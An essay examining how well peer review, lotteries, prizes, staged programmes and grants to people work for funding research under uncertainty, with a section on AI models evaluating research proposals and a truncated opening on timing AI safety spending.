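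The main objection to the essay is that it discusses the wrong AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that company leaders who promise rapid scientific progress mean future systems very different from the language models of July 2025. How scientists use a drafting tool is weak evidence about a system that can do the research itself. The objection looks stronger now than it did then, at least in mathematics, where AI agents solved a Millennium problem just over a year later.

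Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a computer can check a proof. A proposed drug still needs trials in people, so producing candidates ten times as fast would mostly lengthen the queue for trials, unless AI also made the trials faster or better at identifying drugs that work. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that a proof nobody understands is of limited use to mathematicians, who want understanding as well as answers. They accept that this matters less in fields such as weather forecasting, where people mainly want the result.

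So far, neither the hoped-for acceleration nor the feared damage is easy to see in the published record. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in vocabulary, structure and range of topics continued much as before. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, but largely because journals had standardised their formats. The study measured how scientists write, so it could have missed a change in how much they discover. Its data also stop at the end of 2025, before AI's largest results in mathematics.

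## How well can reviewers tell which research will succeed?

Funders usually ask other scientists to score proposals before deciding which to support, a process called peer review. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Why do reviewers disagree?* that more than 95% of academic medical research funding goes through peer review. Funders are right to concentrate their money on the best-scored projects if the scores predict success well. If they don't, a funder who relies on them makes the same mistake as the funder who was 90% sure of an approach when the evidence supported only even odds.

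### What the scores predict

The largest tests use records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's biggest funder of biomedical research. Its review panels give applications a percentile rank, and one at the 10th percentile has beaten about 90% of the others. The NIH funds applications mostly in rank order until the money runs out. In 2013, it funded 14% of them.

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' percentile scores for 137,215 grants funded from 1980 to 2008 with what the grants produced. Within the same field and year, a grant that scored ten points worse received about 20% fewer citations. The gap was still 15% among applicants with similar publication records, experience and institutions, so reviewers were probably not just favouring well-known applicants, whose papers get cited anyway. In that comparison, a grant that scored ten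 points worse also led to 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, the economist Lars Lefgren said that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached almost the opposite conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, percentiles explained less than 1% of the variation in citations. If a grant from the more-cited half were paired at random with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only grants at percentiles 0 to 2 clearly stood out. Even among the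 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the second analysis, a grant that scored ten points worse received 96 fewer citations on average, which is a lot when the typical grant received 128. But the standard deviation around the prediction was about 600 citations. An agency that funds thousands of grants can therefore raise its average by following the scores, while a foundation choosing between two good proposals learns very little from them. If reviewers were right 54% of the time about two rival approaches, the best way to divide a budget of 100 in the earlier two-approach model would be 54–46.

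The other part of the explanation is what statisticians call range restriction. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later success across all applications. Among the best-scored fifth, the correlation falls to about 0.26, because the scores there are similar while luck and other influences on success vary nearly as much as before. Reviewers could be quite good at separating strong applications from weak ones and still be poor at ranking the strong ones. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can spot seriously flawed applications.

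Even after correcting for range restriction, the scores are not good predictors. Fang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 in the top fifth, which implies, by the same calculation in reverse, a correlation of only about 0.19 across all applications. This figure is rough because the calculation assumes bell-shaped distributions, and citations are far more lopsided. Nobody can check it directly, because neither study includes the rejected applications. Citations are also an imperfect measure of a grant's value, so reviewers may be better or worse judges of value than either study suggests.

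### Whether reviewers agree with each other

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) asked whether reviewers agree with one another, a simpler question that can be answered without waiting for results. They had 43 reviewers rate 25 NIH applications, following the agency's own procedure, and found no agreement about which were better. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* explains that each reviewer was consistent, giving worse scores to applications in which they had found more weaknesses. But two reviewers who each found three weaknesses might give very different scores.

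Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion and rose to 0.67 within a panel as its members persuaded each other. But agreement between different panels that discussed the same applications was −0.05, so the decision on an application depended on which panel reviewed it.

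These results are also subject to range restriction, because the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, looked at 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. They measured reliability, which is

reliability of one reviewer = variation between applications ÷ (variation between applications + variation between reviewers of the same application)

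The inter-rater reliability of the scores, a measure of how consistently reviewers rate the same applications, was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. By a common rule of thumb, 0.61 is good. Among only the top two-thirds or so of the applications, reliability fell to zero.

This fall is partly an artefact, because Erosheva and colleagues chose the top applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Among applications with nearly equal averages, one reviewer's high score has to go with another's low one. If someone had instead picked out the truly best 18%, about the share the 25 applications came from, one reviewer's reliability would drop from 0.34 to about 0.10, within the range of 0 to 0.14 consistent with the data of Pier and colleagues. If a panel of three had picked them, with ordinary mistakes, it would drop only to about 0.2. So the narrow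 range of quality among the applications probably explains much of the disagreement in the experiment, but perhaps not all.

Other funders' reviewers do not agree much more, even over a full range of applications. Hesselberg and colleagues studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that a single reviewer's reliability was between 0.18 and 0.29. The funders used about four reviewers per application, but would need roughly 8 to 14 to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Choosing better reviewers would probably not help much, because only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from lasting differences between reviewers, and specialists chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than the others. However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* found high agreement about applications to a European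 fellowship programme.

Reviewers agree most easily about bad proposals. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82% of the poorer cases but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Most funders can afford to support only a small share of applications, so they have to choose among the proposals reviewers disagree about most, which is one reason some funders now use lotteries.

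More reviewers would improve reliability, but that alone would not make the scores predict much. An average score with a reliability of 0.61 could correlate with a project's results at up to 0.78 (the square root of 0.61), but the estimate from the NIH data was about 0.19. Most of the gap must come from something other than disagreement among reviewers, such as errors they share, luck in the research, or the weakness of citations as a measure.

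### Novel proposals

A dislike of unfamiliar ideas would be a shared error of this kind. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews studies from several funders and concludes that novel projects are at a disadvantage. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues counted a proposal as novel if it combined medical subject terms that no earlier paper had combined. Reviewers gave novel proposals lower scores, mainly because they marked down the most novel ones. The European Research Council, which the EU created to fund high-risk research, was less likely to choose applicants who had published very novel work, especially early in their careers.

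The penalty for novelty may arise when reviewers meet. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, individual reviewers scored novel and conventional proposals about equally. After panels discussed the proposals, novel ones were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same scores. The average success rate was 21.4%, so novel proposals lost roughly one award in twelve.

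Reviewers who mark down novel proposals may be right about the likely results and still give bad advice to a funder who wants breakthroughs. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan reported in 2017 on papers that cited combinations of journals no earlier paper had cited together. These papers were more likely than others to become highly cited, but also more likely to attract few or no citations. They were cited more on average, which suggests that a funder who avoids such work gives up some impact. But the study covered only published papers, so it left out novel projects that failed too badly to publish. Other research found that jumps into unexplored chemistry had a small expected reward, and that scientists' work had less impact the further they moved from their previous subject.

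Wang and colleagues also found that novel papers took longer to become highly cited. This makes the NIH evidence harder to interpret, because citation counts may understate the value of novel work for years, and reviewers may undervalue it too. Li and Agha found that grants with better scores produced more of the very best papers, and took this as evidence that reviewers reward risky projects with great potential. But they could observe only funded grants, so if panels rejected the most unusual proposals, they could not see what those might have achieved.

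Franzoni and Veugelers describe several features that seem to raise the odds of a breakthrough, including new methods, unusual combinations of knowledge and neglected topics. They stress that none of these is necessary or sufficient. One study they review found that the most-cited papers were mostly conventional, with a small unusual element. Suppose one in 100 ordinary projects leads to a breakthrough, and three in 100 projects with one of these features do. A funder who supports 200 projects with such a feature can expect six breakthroughs instead of two, but about 194 of the projects will not lead to one, and the funder cannot tell in advance which.

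### Whether an experiment will repeat

Scientists can be overconfident even when the question is narrower than the value of a whole project. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked cancer researchers to forecast whether a large replication project would reproduce particular published experiments. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect. The project had results for five of the studies by the time of the paper, and none succeeded. A 75% forecast for something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.56, while a 50% forecast gets 0.25 (lower is better).

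Researchers whose work was more widely cited made more accurate forecasts, but those who knew more about the specific topic made less accurate ones. If the forecasts had been right and the five results unrelated, all five would have failed about one time in 1,000. But as with the forecasts of AI progress, a single mistake may explain all the misses. Here, the researchers may have misjudged how hard it is to repeat another laboratory's methods. Because every attempt failed, the test also can't show whether the researchers could tell more reliable experiments from less reliable ones, which is what a funder would most like to know.

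### Detecting breakthroughs from publication data

Kris Willis, a former NIH official, thinks funders can identify coming breakthroughs without relying on reviewers' opinions. *Making Our Own Luck* describes a method that sorts about 18 million biomedical papers into some 50,000 topics. Willis and colleagues examined the earlier years of the topics behind 21 breakthroughs. Each topic showed a burst of new papers, an influx of work from other topics, and rapidly growing influence. They say this signal appears on average five years before a transformative discovery and up to thirty years before a major prize. They then looked for it in the years 1994 to 1997, found 18 cases, and could trace 17 of them to a breakthrough.

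Seventeen out of 18 is a striking result, and the true rate is probably above 70% even allowing for the small sample, but that assumes the judges could recognize a breakthrough. Some of the 17 won Nobel Prizes, but another was a set of questionnaires about the quality of life of people with HIV, for which Willis and colleagues could find no significant recognition. The questionnaires may well have been very important, but someone who looks back at a fast-growing topic thirty years later will often find an important result. A stricter test would have judges rate these topics alongside others of similar size, without knowing which had shown the signal, and would leave out the breakthroughs used to develop it.

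The figure also doesn't measure how many breakthroughs the method misses. The method finds four or five signals a year, and many important discoveries may never produce one.

In at least one of Willis's examples, the signal came after the main discovery. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues identified the gene for the appetite hormone leptin in 1994, and three prominent papers in 1995 showed what the hormone did. The signal became clear in data from 1996, once other scientists had rushed into the field. That was 14 years before Friedman won a major prize for the work, early enough to help a funder support the follow-up research but too late to help anyone decide whether to fund the search for the gene. Willis also mentions Katalin Karikó, who struggled for years to win grants for the research that led to mRNA vaccines. A method that detects crowds of scientists would probably have missed her work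 while few others were interested in it.

Willis acknowledges that the sample is small and that signals can mislead. The painkiller Vioxx produced a signal, but its maker later withdrew it because it caused serious heart problems. Willis therefore proposes finding about 30 signals from 2018 to 2023, giving strong support to a random half of the topics for around $300 million a year, and comparing the two halves after five and ten years. This experiment would provide much better evidence than another study of past research, because nobody would know the outcomes when choosing the topics.

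But if the method is as accurate as it seems, about 14 of the 15 topics without extra support should produce a breakthrough anyway. The extra money could then do little except make breakthroughs arrive sooner. To test the prediction, researchers would also need to follow topics that showed no signal.

### AI as a judge of research

AI models can review proposals far more cheaply than people, but how well they do it depends on what they have to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

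The 77% measures how often experts share a colleague's firmest opinions. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by an AI model, and at first they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement rose to 68% where a researcher felt strongly confident. The final test, which produced the 77%, used only pairs of proposals that such a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Experts would agree much less often on typical pairs, as the NIH reviewers did.

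The model's 60% is also uncertain, since chance could move a score on 92 pairs by about ten points either way. Some of the models' errors look like real faults. Fable 5 gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to, and several other models changed their estimates considerably when the two proposals swapped places. But nobody carried out the projects, so a model that judged their value perfectly could still have scored badly by disagreeing with the researchers. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* added that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model had used few words to reason, which may be too little for either to form a considered opinion.

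A model did much better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 recruited experts eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model or expert proposed one experiment at a time, and a separate AI program ran it and reported the result before the next proposal. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. The best expert attempt used 2.3 times as much computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same quality of result. Claude also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

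The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

| | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Which of two projects is better | Which experiment to run next on a given problem |
| Correct answer | The preference of an experienced researcher | A measured score on data the model has not seen |
| Feedback | None | A report after every experiment |
| Can the model beat people? | No, since people's opinions are the standard | Yes |

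Feedback is probably the most important difference. In TasteVal, a model that chose a poor experiment found out within hours and could try something else, so learning quickly mattered more than foreseeing the result. In TASTE, a model had to commit to a judgement about work nobody had done. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave everyone the problem and a way to score the answer, while a funder first has to decide which problems are worth solving. They say they chose tasks for their quick feedback and easily checked results, so their result may overstate how well models would do elsewhere.

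Grant review is more like TASTE. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström (2026) had medium-sized open models score applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The models' scores correlated with the experts' scores at only 0.22 on average, though stronger models might do better. Experts' own scores predict results so weakly that this low correlation doesn't show the models were poor judges.

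Comparing AI scores with the results of old grants would be more informative, but if a model's training data includes the later papers, its scores may reflect those results instead of predicting them. A fair test needs either a model trained only on text from before the grants or new proposals whose results are still years away.

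## Which ways of funding research work best when winners cannot be picked?

Reviewers can usually recognise a weak proposal, but they are poor at ranking the strong ones. A funder can therefore ask them only to remove the weak proposals, then draw lots among the rest. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* calls this a partial lottery and names the Health Research Council of New Zealand as the first major agency to run one, in 2013.

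A partial lottery helps a funder who can recognize good proposals but can't rank them. It does little for funders who know their goal but not how to reach it, or who don't know what the goal should be. They need other methods, such as prizes, rival projects with early tests, or long grants to individual scientists.

### The effort that contests waste

People usually defend lotteries as fairer than a ranking that depends on which reviewers a proposal happens to get. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, make a different argument, which is that contests waste researchers' time. In their model, each scientist has a project of a certain value and decides how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal takes more time away from research, though someone with a better idea can write one more easily. The scientist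 chooses the strength that gives the highest

payoff = chance of funding × (value of the research + career reward) − research lost while writing

The career reward is the promotion or prestige that a grant brings, which benefits the scientist but not the funder. Some of the time spent writing a proposal is useful, because writing can sharpen the idea.

Suppose reviewers judge perfectly and the funder supports the top 15%. The winners have to write proposals so strong that the scientist just below the line wouldn't gain by matching them. For the weakest winning project, the writing therefore uses up everything the research is worth. If the funder instead draws lots for the same number of awards among the top 45%, each qualifying proposal has a one in three chance, so nobody has reason to put in as much work. With perfect reviewers and Gross and Bergstrom's baseline assumptions, in which the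 best possible project is worth 1, the model gives these results:

| Average per funded project | Contest for the top 15% | Lottery among the top 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the research | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Research lost to writing proposals | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Net gain | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Net gain if a grant also brings a career reward of 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.09 |

The lottery funds worse projects on average but still comes out ahead. In the last row, the contest costs science more than it produces.

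These figures only illustrate the argument, because Gross and Bergstrom didn't fit their assumptions to data. Assuming perfect reviewers also makes contests look more wasteful than they are. When reviewers struggle to tell the best proposals apart, top applicants gain little from more polishing and do less of it. The more general result is that a contest becomes inefficient as the share of winners shrinks, while the efficiency of a lottery depends only on how many proposals qualify.

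Some evidence suggests that applicants behave as the model assumes. In 2014 Australia's main medical funder halved the length of its application, and researchers spent more time on it. The value of the grant seems to have affected how long they spent more than the length of the form did.

### What happened when funders drew lots

Since 2022 the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small grants by lottery among the proposals that pass a quality bar. About 60% of applicants pass, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round it made 244 awards, a success rate of 19%, so a proposal above the bar probably had about a one in three chance of being funded.

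Since the British Academy switched to partial randomisation, the number of applications has risen by about 70%, from around 600 a round to over 1,100. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship schemes and also found a rise, of roughly 500 applicants a year. A wider range of people now apply, which the Academy wanted. But with 70% more applicants, the total time spent on proposals falls only if each applicant spends less than about 59% as long as before. It is too early to know how good the research is, and the Academy has extended the trial to 2028 partly to find out.

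A German foundation for innovation in higher education held its lottery before the review. In 2024 it received 6,033 short expressions of interest, drew 500 at random, and asked only those applicants for full proposals. Reviewers then chose 152 projects. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that applying, reviewing and administering cost €4.2 million, or 8.4% of the money awarded, compared with €13.1 million, or 26.3%, for an ordinary contest.

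The saving is an estimate based on what applicants said they would have done in an ordinary contest, which never took place. More than nine-tenths of the ideas also never reached reviewers, so they could not reject the weak ones before the draw. Holding the lottery first makes sense mainly when full proposals are expensive compared with the grants.

The best-known comparison of research results comes from the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, which gave grants of up to €120,000 for risky ideas. From 2017, a jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round, and the foundation then drew the same number at random from all the eligible ones. Knoke's article for the foundation, *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, reports that 60% of projects in both groups led to publications. Patent applications were also similar. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025)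 adds that all the jury members came to favour the process, although some had doubted it at first.

The jury's choices don't seem to have been much better than chance, but the test was too small to rule out a useful difference. The foundation funded only 183 projects in the whole programme, including those from before the lottery. If each group had 70 projects and 60% of each produced a publication, for example, the true rates could still differ by about 16 percentage points in either direction. Whether a project produced any publication is also a poor measure of breakthroughs, which were the reason for funding risky ideas.

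Funders often hope that a lottery will also reduce bias. NERC (2025), the British funder of environmental science, found only a small effect when it drew lots among proposals just below its top band. After the draw, white applicants' success rate was about nine percentage points higher than other applicants', but an average draw would have left a gap of about twelve points, so some of the apparent improvement was luck. Even a lottery among all fundable proposals could not have narrowed the gaps much, because reviewers had already decided which proposals were fundable.

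### How wide the lottery should be

After running its own simulations and trials, the UK Metascience Unit concluded in *A year in metascience (2025)* that the evidence was too weak to call partial lotteries a highly effective tool. Coe gives one reason for doubt in *Metascience comes of age*. If reviewers score one proposal 0.2 marks above another, that suggests some difference between them, and a funder who ignores that gap needs a reason not to ignore a gap of one mark or ten.

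Whether to draw lots between proposals should depend on the size of the error in their scores. If a different set of reviewers would often move a proposal by half a point, a gap of 0.2 means very little and a gap of three means a lot. A lottery among all proposals above a single quality bar ignores this. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that a clearly stronger proposal can then lose to a weaker one. A funder can avoid the problem by supporting the clear winners outright and drawing lots only among proposals whose scores are too close to separate.

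More reviewers would shrink the group that needs a lottery. When the Metascience Unit had applicants review each other, agreement rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, on a scale of 0 to 1. Decisions also came about three months sooner. But the scores would probably still predict results only weakly.

Scores near the cut-off do seem to contain some information. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, examined 10,625 papers rejected by a leading AI conference to compare ways of finding those later cited most. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have yielded papers that ranked 6.6 percentile points higher by citations than papers chosen by lottery.

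That gain is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and it overstates how much a partial lottery would lose, because Wang's draw included papers that a quality bar would have removed. Wang also couldn't verify a citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. But the comparison does include rejected papers, whereas most studies of grants can't follow the proposals that nobody funded.

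Wang's main target was the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used one since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. A golden ticket should help if panels reject unusual ideas that one person correctly believes in. In Wang's data, papers with one unusually keen reviewer did no better than a lottery once their average score was taken into account. But reviewers with a real ticket might use knowledge that their scores don't show. Wang also measured average citations, while the ticket is meant to find rare successes.

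### Funding people instead of projects

All these methods require scientists to describe a project in advance. A funder who doubts that anyone can do this well can instead choose scientists and let them decide what to work on. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, appoints biomedical researchers for renewable terms of several years and lets them change direction. An ordinary NIH grant, by contrast, supports a particular plan for three to five years.

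*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers and mostly relied on NIH grants, weighting the second group so that its earlier achievements matched those of the first. After appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers than expected and about 96% more in the most-cited 1%. They also published about 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had written before.

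The extra flops may mean that the investigators were taking more risks, as the economists inferred, but publishing 39% more papers at the old failure rate would also produce about 39% more flops. The increase in top papers is harder to explain by volume, since it implies that each paper was about 40% more likely to be a major success.

Wang calls this study the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work, but it can't show that freedom was the cause. Howard Hughes also gave its investigators generous budgets and prestige, and its selectors may have noticed promise that wasn't visible in their earlier publications. Everyone in the study was already an outstanding scientist, so a similar grant might do much less for an average one.

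Many scientists say they would use such freedom. In a survey of researchers who had received rapid Covid-19 grants, 78% said they would change their work "a lot" if they had steady funding without constraints, and 44% said they would pursue ideas that others thought unlikely (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021, *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*). It is less certain that they would do so, especially if they still had to impress the people deciding on their next job.

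Funders who back people rather than projects still have to decide which people to back. Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* that choosing people by the standard signs of achievement may reinforce advantages they already have. An unknown scientist with an unpopular idea, such as Szilard in 1934, would have had little chance of being chosen this way.

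### Rival projects that the funder can stop

If a funder knows what it wants but not how to get it, it can start several projects and drop the ones that fail early tests. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, often works this way. It hires programme managers for a few years, gives them unusual freedom to choose teams, and has them set targets that determine which teams get more money.

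In 2002 DARPA paid five companies to outline designs for a new kind of supercomputer. It kept three for the next stage, at about $50 million each, and in 2006 paid Cray and IBM about $250 million each to develop their machines. These two later stages cost about $650 million, whereas taking all five companies through both would have cost about $1.5 billion. Having a second company was useful even at the last stage, because Cray turned its design into a successful product, while the cost led IBM to withdraw in 2011 from the largest project that was to use its machine.

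This case shows how staged funding saves money but not whether DARPA stopped the right projects, because nobody knows what the three rejected companies would have built. An early test helps only if it predicts the final result. A project that needs ten years to show any promise will fail a test at two years, however good it is. Parr and colleagues also warn that fixed milestones can stop a team from adapting when a discovery suggests a different direction.

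ARPA-E, an energy agency modelled on DARPA, lets its programme directors choose projects without a panel vote. They tend to pick proposals that reviewers disagree about or describe as creative. Wang cites a 2024 study by Goldstein and Kearney that found no significant reduction in the projects' short-term performance. But the reason for taking such risks is the chance of a large later success, which short-term measures can't detect.

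### Paying after the result

A prize goes further and leaves the choice of method to the competitors. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the first driverless vehicle to finish a desert course of about 142 miles. It didn't have to decide beforehand which sensors or software would work. Fifteen vehicles started, and none got further than about seven miles. The following year, with a prize of $2 million, five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's won.

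A prize can also reward someone who knows something the reviewers don't. Gross and Bergstrom explain this in their 2021 paper by imagining a field in which 70% of researchers are sure there is no life on Mars and 30% are equally sure there is. An experiment that settled the question would be worth 1 to anyone who had to change their mind and nothing to anyone else.

If 30% of scientists in a field believe in Martian life and 70% do not, a believer who plans to test for it expects the result to surprise 70% of colleagues, so the experiment's expected value once published is 0.7. But a scientist who has to apply for a grant first meets reviewers who are all sure that the experiment will confirm what they already think. If they consider only what they themselves would learn, they will all value it at zero. If they consider what the whole field would learn, the 70% who do not believe in Martian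 life will value it at 0.3 and the 30% who do will value it at 0.7, for an average of 0.42. A funder could therefore make proposal review less cautious by telling reviewers to consider what the whole field would learn.

Rewarding results has its own drawbacks. Journals already judge completed work, and some researchers respond by reporting only their most striking findings or by searching the data until something looks significant. Prizes also arrive too late to pay for the work. A team that must spend $1 million for a one in five chance of winning needs a prize of more than $5 million to profit on average, and it must raise the $1 million itself. Prizes therefore suit companies and well-funded laboratories better than young scientists with no savings.

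A funder can reduce this problem by giving grants to people whose completed work was good and letting them spend the money on whatever comes next. In their 2019 paper, Gross and Bergstrom suggest this as an alternative to lotteries, because scientists would then compete by doing research instead of writing proposals. They acknowledge that it could make successful scientists ever richer and create new barriers for people from under-represented groups. Scientists would also start working towards whatever measure of success the funder used.

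### Can anyone steer science?

Prizes and staged projects need a goal, and people have long argued about whether science should have one. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that it should not. He compared scientists to people working together on a giant jigsaw puzzle, who do best if each watches the others and looks for the next piece that fits. A manager couldn't plan their work, because nobody knows what the finished picture looks like.

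Polanyi concluded that science advances by unpredictable steps and that its practical benefits are "doubly unpredictable". He recalled that in January 1945 someone on a BBC radio programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded six months later.

The example supports Polanyi's claim that scientists can't foresee uses more strongly than it supports his claim that nobody can guide research usefully. A funder can't know which experiment will improve batteries but can make an improvement more likely by paying more chemists to work on them. Polanyi also wanted established scientists to judge the merit of one another's work, rather than have all ideas supported equally, but the evidence from grant scores suggests that they do this less well than he hoped.

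In the 1960s two American agencies tried to settle the matter by tracing useful technologies back to the research behind them. They reached opposite conclusions:

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Technologies | 20 weapon systems | Five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder |
| How far back it looked | About 20 years | About 50 years, sometimes more |
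| Contributions identified | About 700 | About 340 |
| Share from research with no practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |

Much of the difference comes from how far back each study went. TRACES found that research without a practical aim was most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation, and that development work came near the end. Hindsight mostly did not cover the earlier period.

Suppose a technology depended on 100 contributions made in the 50 years before it appeared. Seventy came from research with no practical aim, and 60 of those were made more than 20 years before the technology appeared. The other 30 came from research with a practical aim, all in the last 20 years. Someone who looked back 50 years would find that 70% of the contributions had no practical aim, but looking back only 20 years would give 25% (10 of 40).

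That still isn't 0.3%, so other differences probably mattered too. Hindsight studied weapons and looked for what made each one better than its predecessor, which favours recent engineering. Each agency also found that the kind of research it paid for was the important kind. Neither study shows where a funder's next dollar will do most good. Both started from technologies that worked, so they left out research of either kind that led nowhere, and they counted contributions without comparing the cost of each kind of research.

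Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, revived the argument for steering research in *Saving Science*, an essay in The New Atlantis. He disagrees with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research and claimed in 1945 that progress comes from "the free play of free intellects". Sarewitz calls this a beautiful lie. He argues that computers, jet aircraft, satellites and the internet came from science that the Defense Department directed towards its own needs, and that 11 of the 13 technologies essential to the iPhone go back to military investment.

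Sarewitz's most interesting case is a breast cancer programme that Congress gave to the Army in 1992. Patients helped to choose the projects. In its first round, the programme funded research on a targeted treatment that NIH reviewers had rejected several times, and this led to the drug Herceptin. The lead scientist credited the patients with making the programme open to unconventional ideas. But after the programme had received about $2 billion, Fran Visco, the campaigner who had done most to create it, complained that scientists were chasing fashionable topics and that there was little to show for the money. Sarewitz thinks the Army lacked the control over the whole process that it had with weapons.

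These cases refute the strongest version of Polanyi's view by showing that steering can work, but Sarewitz chose them from the successes, so they don't show that it usually works better. The Defense Department was also an unusual funder because it bought early computers and transistors that had no other large market, which few research foundations could do. Some of its money also went to university departments with broad freedom to choose their own problems, so it is hard to credit steering for everything that followed.

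### Keeping some money free of goals

A funder with a definite mission can still set aside a fixed share of its resources for research without one. The manufacturing company 3M, for instance, has long let its technical staff spend 15% of their time on their own ideas, and one employee used that time to help develop the Post-it note. A single success doesn't show that the policy works, since nobody knows what the staff would otherwise have done with the time.

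The loss from reserving a share of the budget is easier to estimate. In the earlier model of a funder with a budget of 100, spending all of it on an approach known to be right gives an 86% chance of success. Setting aside 10 units lowers this to 83%. The drop is small because a well-funded programme gains little from its last units of funding. It would be larger for a programme that was already short of money.

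A funder can't make a similar calculation of the return on money it reserves for research without set goals. If it could list the likely discoveries and their values, it would have goals for the money. It has to choose the share by deciding how much it can afford to lose. It also has to protect that share, because managers under pressure will find it easier to cut research when nobody can promise results.

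### Choosing a method by what the funder doesn't know

When reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but cannot reliably rank those in between, a funder should support the few clear winners, reject the weak proposals and draw lots among the rest. This approach is most worthwhile for schemes that award many small grants and have low success rates, because applicants can easily spend more on proposals than the research is worth. For a handful of very large grants, extra reviews cost little compared with the grants themselves, so it makes sense to pay for more reviews before drawing lots.

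A lottery is a poor choice when the goal is clear but the best approach is unknown. Suppose ten proposals are good enough to fund, eight of them use the same approach, and the funder can afford three. A random draw would pick only proposals using that approach about 47% of the time. The funder should instead choose proposals with different approaches. If an early test can tell which approaches are failing, the funder should pay for the first stage of each and stop the ones that fail. If no early test can do this but success would be easy to recognise, a prize is better, provided that capable teams can fund their own work.

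When the goal is unknown, neither milestones nor prizes will work, because nobody can say what the researchers should achieve. Long grants to people are the best-supported option, although most of the evidence comes from a single study of elite scientists. The funder should choose people who disagree with one another, or it may pay for the same idea many times. It should also expect to wait, because in TRACES, research with no practical aim typically came 20 to 30 years before the innovation. A funder that judges such research after five years will probably stop too soon.

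## How should uncertainty about AI's future shape spending and policy on AI?

Research on AI safety, which aims to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, has an unknown deadline. A method for controlling a very capable AI is of little use if researchers finish it after the AI arrives. Published forecasts of that arrival range from 2027 to the 2040s and beyond, so funders have to decide when to spend as well as which projects to support.

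### Early work and late work

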